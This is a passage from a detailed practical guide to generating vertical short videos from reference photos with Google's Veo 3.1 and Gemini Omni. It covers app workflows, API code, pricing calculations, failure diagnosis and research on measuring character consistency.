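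Small faces have the same problem. If a face is 40 pixels high in a 720p clip, each eye covers only a few pixels, and a slight change to an eye can make the character look like a different person. *FLUX Video Upscale*, a Black Forest Labs guide to a non-Google product, describes a choice between a precise mode, meant to preserve faces, text and logos, and a creative mode, which gives a sharper picture but can change faces and products. Google has not said where Veo's upscaler falls between the two. A closer shot is the best protection because it gives any upscaler more of the face to work with.

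Generating a smaller picture first and then upscaling it can still avoid some errors in anatomy. *One Small Step in Latent, One Giant Leap for Pixels* (2025) tested SDXL, an image model, by generating pictures directly at four resolutions. The number of images with incorrect anatomy rose from none at the lowest resolution to 13 at the highest, and the number with too many or too few limbs rose from none to seven. Upscaling won't fix errors already in the small picture, such as a hand with six fingers.

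### Does Veo upscale to 4K or generate it directly?

Google has given different descriptions of how Veo 3.1 produces the higher resolutions. Wong called the process upscaling, and Fortin wrote of "enhancement techniques". But Google says in its developer guide that Veo 3.1 can "directly generate 720p, 1080p or 4k videos".

Both descriptions can be true if "directly" means that a developer makes one request and receives a finished 4K file. Google's other products also suggest a separate upscaling stage. Google lists upscaling to 1080p and 4K in Flow with its own credit costs, and Google Cloud lets developers request "upscale" as a separate task from generating a video. In April 2026, *Introducing Veo 3.1 Lite and a new Veo upscaling capability* (Gupta, 2026) announced a limited preview of an upscaler that accepts videos from Veo, other AI models or ordinary cameras.

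Veo most likely generates a smaller clip, and a second stage enlarges it before delivery. Google has not confirmed that every product works this way or given the clip's original size.

### Which resolution to choose

1080p is normally enough for a phone. Google recommends 1080×1920 for vertical ads on YouTube and sets 720×1280 as the minimum for high definition. A phone with a screen 1080 pixels wide shrinks a vertical 4K video to a quarter of its pixels.

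Vertical video doesn't always need 4K on a large screen either. An ordinary 4K television is 2160 pixels high, so it shows a full vertical picture at 1215×2160, only an eighth larger in each dimension than a 1080×1920 clip. Vertical 4K is mainly useful on screens mounted upright, such as in shop windows.

Wong called 1080p "perfect for editing", but *Upscaling Images & Videos*, a guide from Luma AI, another maker of video models, recommends upscaling after the edit is finished, because later changes can undo some of the benefit. Luma AI's order is better if the user has a separate upscaler. Without one, it is safer to request 1080p from the start, since asking Veo for the same scene again at a higher resolution may produce a different performance. Clips that Veo will extend have to stay at 720p. Google scheduled the larger Veo 3.1 models to retire from Flow on 5 December 2026, and the remaining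 model, Veo 3.1 Lite, also generates at 720p there.

| Use | 720p | 1080p | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone feed | Fine for drafts and casual clips | Best choice for a finished Short | Little visible benefit |
| Further editing | Use for clips that Veo will extend, or when upscaling comes last | Best choice for most edits | Useful for cropping or zooming in, after a check of faces and text |
| Large screen | Likely to look soft | Usually enough for a vertical clip on an ordinary television | Best choice for landscape clips and upright 4K screens |

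## Making a clip in YouTube Shorts, YouTube Create and the Gemini app

YouTube Shorts, YouTube Create and the Gemini app don't let users choose between 1080p and 4K. The user supplies pictures and a prompt, and the app returns a clip. It is now harder to tell which model made the clip. All three apps had Veo 3.1 in January 2026, but in May Google began releasing a newer model, Gemini Omni Flash, in the Gemini app, Flow and YouTube Shorts, according to *Introducing Gemini Omni*. The Gemini app has since switched to Omni. YouTube has added Omni to Shorts and YouTube Create for some tasks, but its help pages from the end of May still describe Veo as the model that makes new clips.

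### YouTube Shorts

A member of YouTube's support team explained the new feature in the site's community forum in January, and PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported the steps:

1. Open the YouTube app and tap Create, the button with the plus sign.
2. Tap "Create video" in the media gallery. The same option is also available from the top right corner.
3. Add up to three images and describe what should happen.
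4. Generate the clip, fill in the Short's details and upload it.

The feature was free. YouTube said the AI tools in Shorts worked in "most countries" for people whose device language was English. But on 31 May 2026, its help page *Create content for Shorts using AI-generated features* listed only 75 countries and territories, none of them in the European Union.

The same page has no instructions for making a clip from three images, so it is unclear whether Shorts still offers the January feature under its old name. Two similar tools are easy to mistake for it. The first generates still pictures from a text prompt, and the creator picks one to turn into a standalone clip. The second, Photo to video, animates a single photo from the creator's gallery and is not available in the United Kingdom. Neither can combine a person from one photo with an object from another.

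YouTube named Veo 3 Fast as the model for "certain" AI tools in Shorts, still at 480p, and directed anyone who wanted 720p to Flow. PPC Land also described the January feature's output as standard definition. If a vertical 480p clip is 480 pixels wide, it has to be enlarged 2.25 times in each direction to fill a phone screen 1080 pixels wide, so small faces and lettering will look soft. YouTube did not mention sound when it launched the feature, but the clips probably have it and last eight seconds, like other Veo 3.1 clips made from reference images. Creators can shorten them before uploading.

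In May, YouTube (2026) introduced Omni in Shorts for remixing, in which a creator changes an existing Short with a prompt and pictures, for example to give the scene a 1990s look or to appear beside the person in it. The creator taps the remix icon and then "reimagine", according to Design Compass' *YouTube Shorts Introduces Gemini Omni Remix* (2026). Remixing is free, but it only works on Shorts whose owners allow it, and the result links back to the original. Because it requires an existing Short, it doesn't replace a tool that starts from three of the creator's own pictures.

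A closer replacement may come through AI Playground, the collection of AI tools in Shorts, where YouTube planned to add Omni "soon". In October, *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) reported another addition to both YouTube apps, an editor that trims pauses and reorders clips in a creator's existing footage on request in a chat.

### YouTube Create

Ingredients to Video kept its name in YouTube Create. On the app's help page, as of 25 May 2026, YouTube gives these steps:

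1. Tap "Generate video" on the editor's toolbar, or tap the banner on the home page.
2. Type a description of the clip.
3. Tap "Add" and upload up to three reference images from the phone's gallery.
4. Tap "Generate".
5. Tap "Use Video" to put the clip on the timeline.

The clip lasts eight seconds. The feature was available in the same five countries as in January: Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand and the United States. YouTube had hoped to add more in the months after the launch. The feature started on Android only, and YouTube had also hoped to bring it to iPhones. By May, the page referred to "mobile devices", so iPhones may now be included. YouTube also warned that only a limited number of creators had the app's AI tools, so some creators in those five countries may not have access.

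YouTube Create has a second Veo tool, which also starts with "Generate video" but works from text alone. The creator writes a prompt in English of up to 900 characters, chooses one of 11 styles and, optionally, a type of light, such as golden hour, and receives four still images. Any of the four can become an eight-second video. A creator who uploaded three photos but sees four stills is probably in the wrong tool. YouTube states the language and length rules only for the text tool, but it is sensible to follow them in both.

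The text tool accepts descriptions of sound in the prompt and uses a 9:16 frame by default. YouTube doesn't state the resolution of clips from either tool. PPC Land reported that the app exports finished projects at 720p or 1080p, but the clips in them may have been generated at a lower resolution and enlarged.

Omni also came to YouTube Create in May, again for free. A few days later, YouTube still called the clip generator Veo on its help page, so it is unclear which of the two models makes an Ingredients to Video clip there in December. These help pages don't list a daily limit for either YouTube app.

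### The Gemini app

The Gemini app no longer uses the name Ingredients to Video. Google now writes of making videos from "photo references", and the user can supply five pictures instead of three. Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps*, as of 24 August 2026, gives the steps for a computer:

1. Go to gemini.google.com, open the sidebar and click "Create video".
2. Choose a template, if one suits the clip.
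3. Click "Add image" and upload up to five pictures. The user can also add one video.
4. Type the prompt, choose the aspect ratio and click "Submit".
5. Wait a few minutes. The user can't continue the same chat during this time but can start another.
6. Ask for changes in the chat, or click "Share" and then "Share on YouTube" or "Download video".

The feature also works on phones. Snyder (2026), in *Gemini Omni is 'like Nano Banana for video'*, used it on a Pixel.

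The fourth step matters most for a Short. Omni makes landscape video from a text prompt unless the user chooses otherwise, but a clip made with a reference image takes that image's shape. Google doesn't explain what happens when some reference images are portrait and others are landscape, so preparing them all in 9:16 avoids an unpredictable result.

Google has changed the app's limits several times since January. In April, it allowed two Veo 3.1 clips a day on its AI Plus plan, three on AI Pro and five on AI Ultra. Subscribers to the two cheaper plans got Veo 3.1 Fast, a quicker version of the model. In May, Google switched the app to a single allowance for all of a subscriber's activity, measured by the computing power each request takes. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the subscriber reaches a weekly limit. AI Plus, at $7.99 a month, has twice the free allowance, and AI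 Pro, at $19.99, has four times as much, as 9to5Google (2026) reported. AI Ultra has five or twenty times the AI Pro allowance, depending on the subscription.

Subscribers can't tell from any of this how many videos to expect. PiunikaWeb (2026) described a post on X by Leon Lin, who used up an Ultra allowance with five Omni videos, at roughly 17 to 19% each. If Lin had the smaller Ultra plan, one such video would have taken about 90% of an AI Pro allowance and more than an entire AI Plus allowance. But the post dates from the first days of the new system, and Google loosened the limits about a week later, according to 9to5Google's *Google adjusts Gemini's new usage limits in response to complaints* (2026). The one change the article describes clearly is a cap on what a single prompt to Gemini 3.1 Pro could use, which may not have helped with video. Subscribers can plan best by making one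 clip first and checking how much of the allowance it used.

As of December 2026, Google's product page for the app, *Gemini Omni*, lists Omni 1.1 Flash as the video model. It makes ten-second clips with sound, and users must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Ultra subscribers have had a newer version since 5 November, according to *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026). They can set the clip length to any whole number of seconds from three to fifteen. Neither of Google's two pages about Omni gives a resolution for the app's clips.

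The Gemini app is available to many people who can't use YouTube's tools. In May, Google offered AI Pro and Ultra in more than 150 countries and territories, including France, Germany and most other EU members. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and some US states can't upload a video for editing, but the restriction doesn't apply to pictures.

### Which app suits which clip

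| App | What it suits | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube Shorts | A quick, free clip for immediate posting; remixes of other people's Shorts | Low resolution; no current instructions for the three-image tool |
| YouTube Create | A generated shot within a longer edited Short | Five countries as of May 2026; eight seconds per clip |
| Gemini app | Clips that need corrections, four or five pictures, or a creator outside YouTube's listed countries | Paid plan; adults only; allowance hard to predict |

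The Gemini app is a poor choice for someone who wants Veo 3.1 in particular, and users can't be sure of getting it in the YouTube apps either. The developer products are more dependable because users select the model by name.

### One Short from three photos

Suppose a woman in New Zealand who makes Shorts about hiking wants a clip of herself in a mountain hut with her kettle, but she has no footage from the hut. She has photos of herself, the kettle and the hut, which fit YouTube's suggestion at the launch to use pictures of the creator, an object and a background.

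She lives in one of the five countries, so she tries YouTube Create first. It's free and has a timeline, which she needs to put the clip between two pieces of real footage.

For the picture of herself, she uses a photo taken from the front against a plain wall, in the red rain jacket she wears in the rest of the video. She rejects a better-looking photo from a summit because her hood hides half her face. She photographs the kettle, which is orange with white spots, from the side so that the spout and handle are visible. For the hut, she picks an upright photo that includes a table with nobody at it. A tin cup also has to appear, but it doesn't need a picture because any tin cup will do.

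**The prompt.** Google has a model for this kind of request on its help page for Google Vids, where Google suggests uploading a woman, a yellow mug and an office and asking for "a woman drinking coffee from this mug, in this office". Each picture has a part in the action. The hiker follows the same plan but adds framing, speech and sound:

> A woman in a red rain jacket sits at the wooden table in the mountain hut, facing the camera, with her face in the upper half of the frame. The orange kettle with white spots stands on the table in front of her. She lifts the kettle, pours tea into a tin cup and looks up. She says: Yes, I carried it all the way up. The camera stays still. Rain falls on the roof. The daylight is soft and realistic.

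This is less than half of the 900 characters YouTube allows in the text tool. She puts a colon before the speech because Google Cloud's *Best practices for generating videos* warns that quotation marks can make the words appear as writing in the picture. She keeps the camera still because pouring tea is hard enough to generate without a camera move.

When the first clip is ready, she checks her face, then the spots on the kettle, then the hut. If the face and hut are right but the kettle is plain orange, she tries again, because the clip is only eight seconds long and the joke depends on the kettle. She could change only the kettle's description, to "the orange enamel kettle covered in large white spots". That makes it easier to see whether the new words helped, though the second clip will still differ in other ways.

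She taps "Use Video", cuts the half second before she moves, and places the clip after real footage of the climb. If her voice in the generated clip doesn't sound like her, she can mute it and record the line with the app's voiceover tool, although her lips may then not match exactly. She exports the project at 1080p to keep the real footage sharp and uploads it with the AI label that YouTube requires for realistic generated scenes.

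In the Gemini app, she could instead keep the clip and ask Omni to replace the plain kettle with the one in the photo. She would attach the photo again, since the app accepts new reference images with each edit. The edit uses part of her allowance, but she doesn't have to generate a new performance that might be worse. She would have to crop all three photos to 9:16 beforehand, and she would have ten seconds to fill, enough time to take a sip after the line.

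### When the app refuses, the tool is missing or a picture has no effect

YouTube may block a prompt that breaks its rules or touches on a sensitive subject. It also designed its tools to help creators avoid making photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. This goal is in tension with YouTube's suggestion to upload a photo of yourself, so some harmless requests will probably fail. You can look for the cause by removing one thing at a time, starting with any names of real people, then any words about violence or injury, then each picture. If only the photo of the person causes the refusal, a drawn or animated style may work.

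The Gemini app can also remove a video after making it if Google's systems detect a possible breach of its terms. Users must have the rights to every picture they upload and can lose their account for a serious breach, so it isn't worth repeatedly rewording a prompt to get a stranger's face past the filter. Subscribers who can't make a video because they have used up their allowance can upgrade or wait for it to refresh.

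If the tool is missing from a YouTube app, the creator can check that it is available in their country and update the app. In Shorts, the device language also has to be English. After that there is little to do but wait, because YouTube releases these features gradually. Someone who has Photo to video but not the three-image tool can use an image model to combine the person, object and background into one vertical picture, then animate that as a first frame. If the Gemini app has no "Create video" button, the account most likely has no paid plan or belongs to someone under 18. Work and school accounts need a suitable Workspace licence, at least under the rules Google published in March for Veo 3.1.

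When a clip doesn't reflect one of the reference pictures, the prompt often fails to include the pictured item in the action. With "A woman in a hut with a kettle", the model can put any kettle on a shelf at the back. "She lifts the orange kettle with white spots" brings the kettle to the front and describes it. If that fails, the creator can leave out the least important picture, such as the hut in the hiker example, and describe its contents in words.

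## Generating clips through the Gemini API

Developers who use the Gemini API can choose the model and resolution, but they have to write a short program. Google charges by the second for Veo and has no free tier for it. Google's *Video generation in the Gemini API* recommends Omni for most new work and Veo 3.1 for particular jobs, such as extending a scene or setting its last frame.

### A vertical clip from three pictures

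The Python program below makes the market scene from the story about the woman in the green coat. It needs Google's google-genai library, an API key, the three reference images and a text file with the prompt.

```python
import time
from google import genai
from google.genai import types

prompt = open("market.txt", encoding="utf-8").read()
client = genai.Client()   # reads the key from GEMINI_API_KEY

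references = [
    types.VideoGenerationReferenceImage(
        image=types.Image.from_file(location=name),
        reference_type="asset",
    )
    for name in ["front.png", "face.png", "market.png"]
]

settings = types.GenerateVideosConfig(
    aspect_ratio="9:16",
    resolution="1080p",
    duration_seconds=8,
    person_generation="allow_adult",
    reference_images=references,
)

operation = client.models.generate_videos(
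    prompt=prompt,
    model="veo-3.1-generate-preview",
    config=settings,
)

while not operation.done:
    time.sleep(10)
    operation = client.operations.get(operation)

result = operation.response
if not result or not result.generated_videos:
    raise SystemExit(f"No video: {operation}")

clip = result.generated_videos[0].video
client.files.download(file=clip)
clip.save("market.mp4")
```

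The prompt can be up to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 4,000 characters of English. The type "asset" marks each picture as a reference image, while a first frame would go in the separate `image` field. If the developer leaves out the aspect ratio and the resolution, Veo makes a landscape clip at 720p.

Google's Python sample for three reference images doesn't run as written. It omits the line that imports `types`, and it defines a variable called `sunglasses_reference` but then passes `glasses_reference`, which doesn't exist.

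The call to `generate_videos` returns before the video is ready. Google starts a job on its servers and sends back an operation, a record with a name and a status. The loop then polls the job, checking every ten seconds whether it has finished. Google says the wait ranges from 11 seconds to six minutes, with the longest waits at peak hours, and higher resolutions take longer. A program that stops waiting after two minutes could therefore abandon a clip that is still being generated. Saving `operation.name` to a file lets a program find the same job again after a crash, so you don't have to pay for a new one.

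Since May 2026, Google has offered webhooks as an alternative to polling: Google's server contacts the developer's server when the job is done. Webhooks suit a service that makes hundreds of clips, but polling is simpler for one Short.

When the job finishes, the video is on Google's server, and the last two lines of the program download and save it. Google deletes its copy after two days.

### Rules that catch people out

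Most of the limits below are in Google's developer guide as of July 2026. The API's change log lists no changes to Veo 3.1 between then and 13 October.

A clip with reference images must last eight seconds, rather than four or six. The same rule applies to any clip at 1080p or 4K, even one made from text alone. A developer who needs only a three-second shot of a character from the reference images has to generate and pay for eight seconds, then trim the clip.

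Each request produces one video, so a developer who wants to choose between three versions of a shot has to send three requests. Every clip runs at 24 frames a second. Many phones film at 30, and an editor who mixes the two will have to convert one of them, which can make movement slightly uneven.

The accepted value of the setting for people depends on the input. With reference images or a first frame, it must be "allow_adult". With text alone, it must be "allow_all", except in the EU, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa, where it must be "allow_adult". Developers outside those regions may therefore have to change the setting when they add images to a text-only program. Judging by the name, a clip with a child in it is likely to fail under "allow_adult".

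Reference images also can't share a request with a first or last frame, so a user can't set the exact opening picture and also supply a separate photograph of the character's face. A developer reported this rule in Duvnjak's *Veo 3.1 Reference Images*, a thread on Google's forum, but Google's guide doesn't state it.

Extension works only at 720p and only on videos that Veo made. Each extension adds seven seconds, and Google allows up to 20 of them, so an eight-second clip can grow to

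$$8 + 20 \times 7 = 148 \text{ seconds}$$

Three extensions bring the clip to 29 seconds, nearly enough for a 30-second Short. Extending a clip could work well for one continuous scene, such as a walk through the market, but it is a poor fit for a story set in four places. Veo can't continue a voice effectively unless the voice is present in the last second of the existing clip, so a character who stops talking early may sound different when she starts again. The developer also has to extend a clip within two days, before Google deletes it, though each extension restarts the two-day period.

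Finally, Google fully supports prompts in English only. Other languages may work, but Google hasn't evaluated them.

### Veo 3.1, Fast and Lite

Google released Veo 3.1 and a Fast variant in October 2025, then added Lite, the cheapest of the three, on 31 March 2026. All three make vertical video with sound.

| | Veo 3.1 | Veo 3.1 Fast | Veo 3.1 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the Gemini API | veo-3.1-generate-preview | veo-3.1-fast-generate-preview | veo-3.1-lite-generate-preview |
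| Reference images | Up to three | Up to three | Probably none |
| First frame | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest resolution | 4K | 4K | 1080p |
| Extension | Yes | Yes | No |

The entry for reference images in Lite includes "probably" because Google contradicts itself. The guide's parameter table has "n/a" under Lite in the row for reference images, but the row about clip length requires Lite clips to last eight seconds "when using reference images", and the row about people also mentions reference images. *Veo 3.1 Lite preview*, Google's page for the model, lists text and images as input and rules out 4K and extension, but doesn't mention reference images. Google's launch post, *Build with Veo 3.1 Lite, our most cost-effective video generation model*, names only text-to-video and image-to-video, which normally means using an image as the first frame.

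The "n/a" is probably correct, because the other two rows look like text that somebody copied from the column for the larger models.

A developer who wants Lite's price can still combine the character and the setting into one vertical picture with an image model, then use that picture as the first frame.

There is a smaller doubt about whether Fast accepts reference images. Google's table lists three for Fast, the same as for the full model, but a developer in Duvnjak's thread listed none in a long guide based on trial and error. Google's table is the better authority, and one eight-second test will settle the question for less than a dollar.

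Choosing by quality is harder. The Decoder's *Google's Veo 3.1 Lite cuts video generation costs by more than half* pointed out that Google hadn't specified how the three differ in quality. Google said Lite is as fast as Fast, so Lite's advantage over Fast is its lower price. The simplest test is to send the same prompt and pictures to Veo 3.1 and Fast a few times each and compare the faces.

### What a 30-second Short costs

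Four eight-second clips make 32 seconds of video, which leaves two seconds to trim. The cost depends mainly on how many attempts each clip takes. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt is usable, and $E$ the average number of attempts for one clip. The developer always makes one attempt, and with probability $1-p$ has to start again from the same position:

$$E = 1 + (1-p)E, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E = \frac{1}{p}$$

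Four clips therefore take $4/p$ attempts on average. At a price of $c$ dollars per second, the expected cost is

$$\frac{4}{p} \times 8 \times c = \frac{32c}{p}$$

If half of all attempts are usable, getting four usable clips takes eight generations, or 64 billed seconds. The table uses the prices Google listed in October 2026.

| Variant and resolution | Price per second | One clip | Four clips, no retries | Eight clips ($p = 0.5$) |
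|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1, 720p or 1080p | $0.40 | $3.20 | $12.80 | $25.60 |
| Veo 3.1, 4K | $0.60 | $4.80 | $19.20 | $38.40 |
| Fast, 720p | $0.10 | $0.80 | $3.20 | $6.40 |
| Fast, 1080p | $0.12 | $0.96 | $3.84 | $7.68 |
| Fast, 4K | $0.30 | $2.40 | $9.60 | $19.20 |
| Lite, 720p | $0.05 | $0.40 | $1.60 | $3.20 |
| Lite, 1080p | $0.08 | $0.64 | $2.56 | $5.12 |

The rows for Lite probably apply only to clips without reference images. With the full model, 1080p costs no more than 720p, so there is little reason to choose 720p unless Veo will extend the clip.

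Eight generations is an average, and at $p = 0.5$ there is a 36% chance of needing more. Twelve generations are enough 93% of the time, and cost $38.40 with Veo 3.1 at 1080p or $11.52 with Fast.

The value of $p$ is also a guess, since Google publishes no success rate. A demanding story in which only a quarter of the clips are usable would take 16 generations, or $51.20 with Veo 3.1 at 1080p. The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If clips keep failing because the reference image hides half of the character's face, most further attempts will fail too, and the developer should change the image before trying again.

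Fast is cheaper per usable clip than the full model unless it fails far more often. At 1080p it costs 30% as much, so if half of the full model's clips are usable, Fast costs less per usable clip as long as more than 15% of its clips are usable. This ignores the time someone spends watching the bad clips, which may be worth more than the difference in price. A reasonable compromise is to test the prompt and pictures on Fast at 720p, where four attempts cost as much as one clip from the full model, and then switch to the full model.

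Making the reference images adds almost nothing to the cost. Google charges about 3.4 cents for a 1024×1024-pixel image from Nano Banana 2.1, its October 2026 image model. The story about the woman in the green coat needs seven images, which would cost about 24 cents if the model makes them all.

Google cut the price of Fast on 7 April 2026 from $0.15 per second to the current $0.10 at 720p and $0.12 at 1080p, so older articles overstate it. Google AI Studio, the website where developers try out the models, showed a price of $0.05 per video for Lite, but that was the price per second. The forum post *Veo 3.1 Lite pricing shows "$0.05 per video"* reports a charge of $0.40 for one eight-second clip.

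### What differs on Google Cloud

Companies can also use Veo 3.1 through Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which was called Vertex AI in January. The model has been generally available there, rather than in preview, since 17 November 2025. According to Google Cloud's *Veo 3.1*, Google won't retire the full model or Fast there before 4 May 2027. Lite is still in preview on both services.

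Google Cloud and the Gemini API use different model names, which is a common source of errors. Google Cloud uses `veo-3.1-generate-001` and `veo-3.1-fast-generate-001`. It scheduled the names ending in "preview" for removal on 2 April 2026, but the Gemini API still requires them.

One request on Google Cloud can return up to four videos. This saves some code when a developer wants several versions of a shot, but the developer still pays for each one. According to Vercel's list of settings, Google Cloud can also save the finished files directly to the customer's own online storage, so the two-day limit matters less.

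Google Cloud charges the same as the Gemini API for clips with sound, but it also sells silent clips, which the Gemini API doesn't offer because its sound is always on. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists silent clips from the full model at $0.20 per second at 720p or 1080p, half the price with sound. At that rate, the eight generations would cost $12.80. Silent clips are an easy way to save money on a film with narration over the whole soundtrack.

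Google Cloud's pages also contain contradictions. The specifications list a maximum of 1080p for Fast, but the price list includes Fast at 4K. For Lite, the specifications mark image input as "not supported" but also give a maximum size for input images.

### When a request fails

Duvnjak wanted product photos to appear in vertical clips and copied Google's method for reference images. Every request failed, at both 720p and 1080p and at all three lengths, with the message "Your use case is currently not supported." Alisa Fortin of Google eventually explained that reference images worked only in landscape at the time. The January update removed that limit, but the case is still useful to know about because the error message didn't show which setting caused the failure.

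The quickest way to find such a setting is to start with a text-only request that works and add one thing at a time, first the reference images with their required settings, then the vertical frame, then the higher resolution. Each successful test on Fast costs less than a dollar.

| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error 400, "Your use case is currently not supported" | A combination of settings that the model doesn't accept | Set eight seconds and "allow_adult", remove any first or last frame, and check that the model isn't Lite |
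| Error 404, model "is not found" | A Google Cloud model name in a Gemini API request | Use the name ending in "preview" |
| Error 400, `inlineData` "isn't supported by this model" | The wrong picture format in a request written without Google's library | Put the picture in a field called `bytesBase64Encoded` |
| Error 400, "Cannot find field" | Fields in the wrong place in such a request | Put the prompt and pictures under `instances` and the settings under `parameters` |
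| The job finishes without a video | A safety filter, or a problem with the soundtrack | Try once more, then change the prompt |
| The download of an old clip fails | Google deleted the file after two days | Generate the clip again |

The advice about `inlineData` comes from the long guide in Duvnjak's thread and conflicts with Google's sample, which uses that field. Python developers can avoid the issue because Google's library formats the pictures for them. The guide also recommends pictures under 1 MB, because large requests can fail before they reach the model.

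A job that finishes without a video is the hardest failure to diagnose. Google filters prompts, uploaded photos and finished videos for offensive content, and it also checks the videos for memorization, in which a model reproduces material from its training data. A prompt that names a real person or a famous film character is a likely cause. Sometimes only the soundtrack causes the block, because of a safety filter or another processing error. Google doesn't charge for blocked videos, so a developer can retry the same request once and pay only if it succeeds. If it fails again, the developer can shorten the dialogue or replace it with a plain description of background noise. If that version works, the dialogue was probably the problem, and the developer can add a separately recorded voice instead.

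## Judging a clip and the evidence on quality

A successful request can still return a clip that isn't worth keeping. People often complain that a character isn't "consistent", which can mean any of three faults: the character doesn't look like the reference image, changes during the clip, or looks different in the next clip.

A clip can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose Veo gives the woman in the green coat the wrong face but keeps it through all 192 frames of an eight-second clip. The clip is stable, but its likeness to the reference is poor. In a second attempt, her face is right, but two of her brass buttons disappear when she turns to the market stall, so the likeness is good but the stability is poor. The third fault, a continuity error, shows only when two clips are compared. Each may look fine on its own, even if her coat has a belt at the back in the market and none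 in the stairwell.

### Measuring likeness and drift

Researchers usually measure likeness with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a picture, and similar pictures get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists by the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If $r$ is the embedding of the reference image and $f_1$ to $f_T$ are the embeddings of $T$ frames, the average likeness is

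$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{r\cdot f_t}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert f_t\rVert}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the reference is (0.8, 0.6) and three frames are (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). Each vector has length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers. For the second frame, it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. The three similarities are 1.00, 0.96 and 0.60. Their average is 0.85, which seems high even though the last frame is far from the reference.

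The same numbers can be used to measure stability. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (Zhang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) defines the distance between two frames as 1 minus their cosine similarity. Here, the distance between the first and last frames is 0.40. If every frame were (0, 1), like the clip with the same wrong face throughout, the distance would be zero but the likeness would be only 0.60.

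Two clips can also both closely resemble the reference but resemble each other less. For example, a market frame at (0.6, 0.8) and a kitchen frame at (0.936, 0.352) each have a similarity of 0.96 to the reference but only 0.84 to each other, because they differ from it in opposite directions. So for a story in several clips, it is worth comparing the clips with each other as well as with the reference pictures.

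The result depends on the network and on what it compares. For people, researchers often use a network trained to recognise faces. *LumosX* (2026), a paper on videos with several people, uses one called ArcFace and gives a score of zero if the person is missing from the clip. For other subjects, *OpenS2V-Nexus* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2025) first uses a detector to find the subject in each frame, then compares only that part with the reference, so the background doesn't affect the score. But it averages only the frames in which the detector finds the subject, so a kettle that vanishes halfway through a clip could still score well.

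There is no general pass mark. In Yuan and colleagues' main comparison, the video model Kling 1.6 had the best overall score, but its average face similarity was only 40%.

Averages can also hide sudden faults. Zhang and colleagues made 30-second videos of moving shapes and added faults to a known share of the shapes, for example by making one vanish or briefly turn into a star. Their own count of faulty shapes followed the true share almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.995$), while the subject score from VBench, a widely used benchmark that compares whole frames, barely changed. When they tested real models, LongLive scored 97.98 out of 100 on VBench for its 60-second videos, although 46% of the subjects in those videos had at least one sudden fault.

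Longer clips also drifted more. Zhang and colleagues tested three commercial models, Kling 3.0, Seedance 2.0 and MiniMax H3, and found that the average distance between a subject's first and last appearance was 0.25 to 0.27 in five-second clips and 0.30 to 0.33 in 15-second ones.

### Asking people instead

In a pairwise test, people see two clips made from the same prompt and pictures and choose the better one. The wording of the question matters because a single question can mix likeness to the reference photos with overall quality. *Custom Forcing* (2026), which presents a method for keeping a subject the same in long videos, asked 30 participants a separate question about each. If nobody has a real preference, each method should win about 50% of the time. Against one rival, *Custom Forcing* won 45.8% of the judgments, too close to 50% to count as a difference.

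To judge consistency across clips, people have to watch several shots together. In *Memento* (2026), a paper describing a system for longer videos, ten people judged 30 cases and could declare ties. They preferred the system to a rival, StoryMem, in 57.3% of comparisons on consistency between shots.

A creator can run a small test of this kind, for example to choose between Veo 3.1 and Fast, but a small sample can mislead. If viewers have no preference, a given model will still win at least 12 of 20 comparisons about a quarter of the time, and 15 or more about 2% of the time. Hiding which model made each clip and varying the order also helps. Even a clear win only shows that one clip is better than the other, and both may be unusable.

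### Why a pasted-in picture scores well

Under the formula above, a video that shows the reference photograph unchanged for eight seconds gets a perfect score of 1.00, because every frame matches the reference. If the woman turns her head and laughs, the score drops, even though the prompt described those actions.

Real models show the same problem. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, rate how natural each subject looked. Among the models they compared on videos of people, VideoMaker had the highest face similarity (76%) and the lowest naturalness score (47%).

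Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Copy-Paste*, tried to measure how much of a high score comes from copying. They had seven open models show an object from a new angle, filling in previously hidden surfaces, and restore a heavily degraded video of a product, using photographs of the product as references. Each model did both kinds of task once with references that differed from the correct answer and once with references taken from the answer itself. The improvement in the second run shows how much a model gains when it can copy.

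Models that scored higher on the conventional likeness test also gained more from copying ($r = 0.91$). VACE-14B came first on the conventional test and Phantom-14B last, but Phantom-14B led when the references differed from the answer. In 2,000 comparisons by people, the conventional scores hardly agreed with human preferences (rank correlation 0.14), while the scores from the new tasks agreed well (0.82 to 0.91). With only seven models, these correlations are rough, but the gap between them is large.

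A close copy of the reference photograph is correct if the prompt asks for the same view, and Phantom-14B did worse than VACE-14B when the references already contained the answer. For automatic scoring, *Aura* (2026) sensibly has an AI judge rate likeness separately from "hard copy", its term for a pasted-in look. A person can do the same by asking whether each clip shows the right woman and whether she belongs in the scene.

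### Google's own comparisons

In October 2025, Google compared Ingredients to Video with rival models, according to Google DeepMind's Veo page. The test used 364 examples, each with a prompt and one to three reference images. Each model made one clip per example, and human raters compared the clips side by side. All the clips were 1280×720, but Veo's lasted eight seconds and the rivals' lasted ten. Raters watched without sound, except when they judged overall preference and the rival model could also generate audio.

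Google reports that Veo led on overall preference and visual quality. It gives no percentages in its written summary and identifies the rivals only as "other leading video generation models". The size of the lead matters because, if each example produced one vote, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, and a 53% win rate could easily be chance.

For extending a scene and for first and last frames, Google also reports that Veo leads in following the prompt, but it reports no such lead for Ingredients to Video. None of its categories for Ingredients to Video measures likeness on its own. Raters may well prefer a more attractive clip even if it shows the wrong person, so the result provides little evidence about identity consistency.

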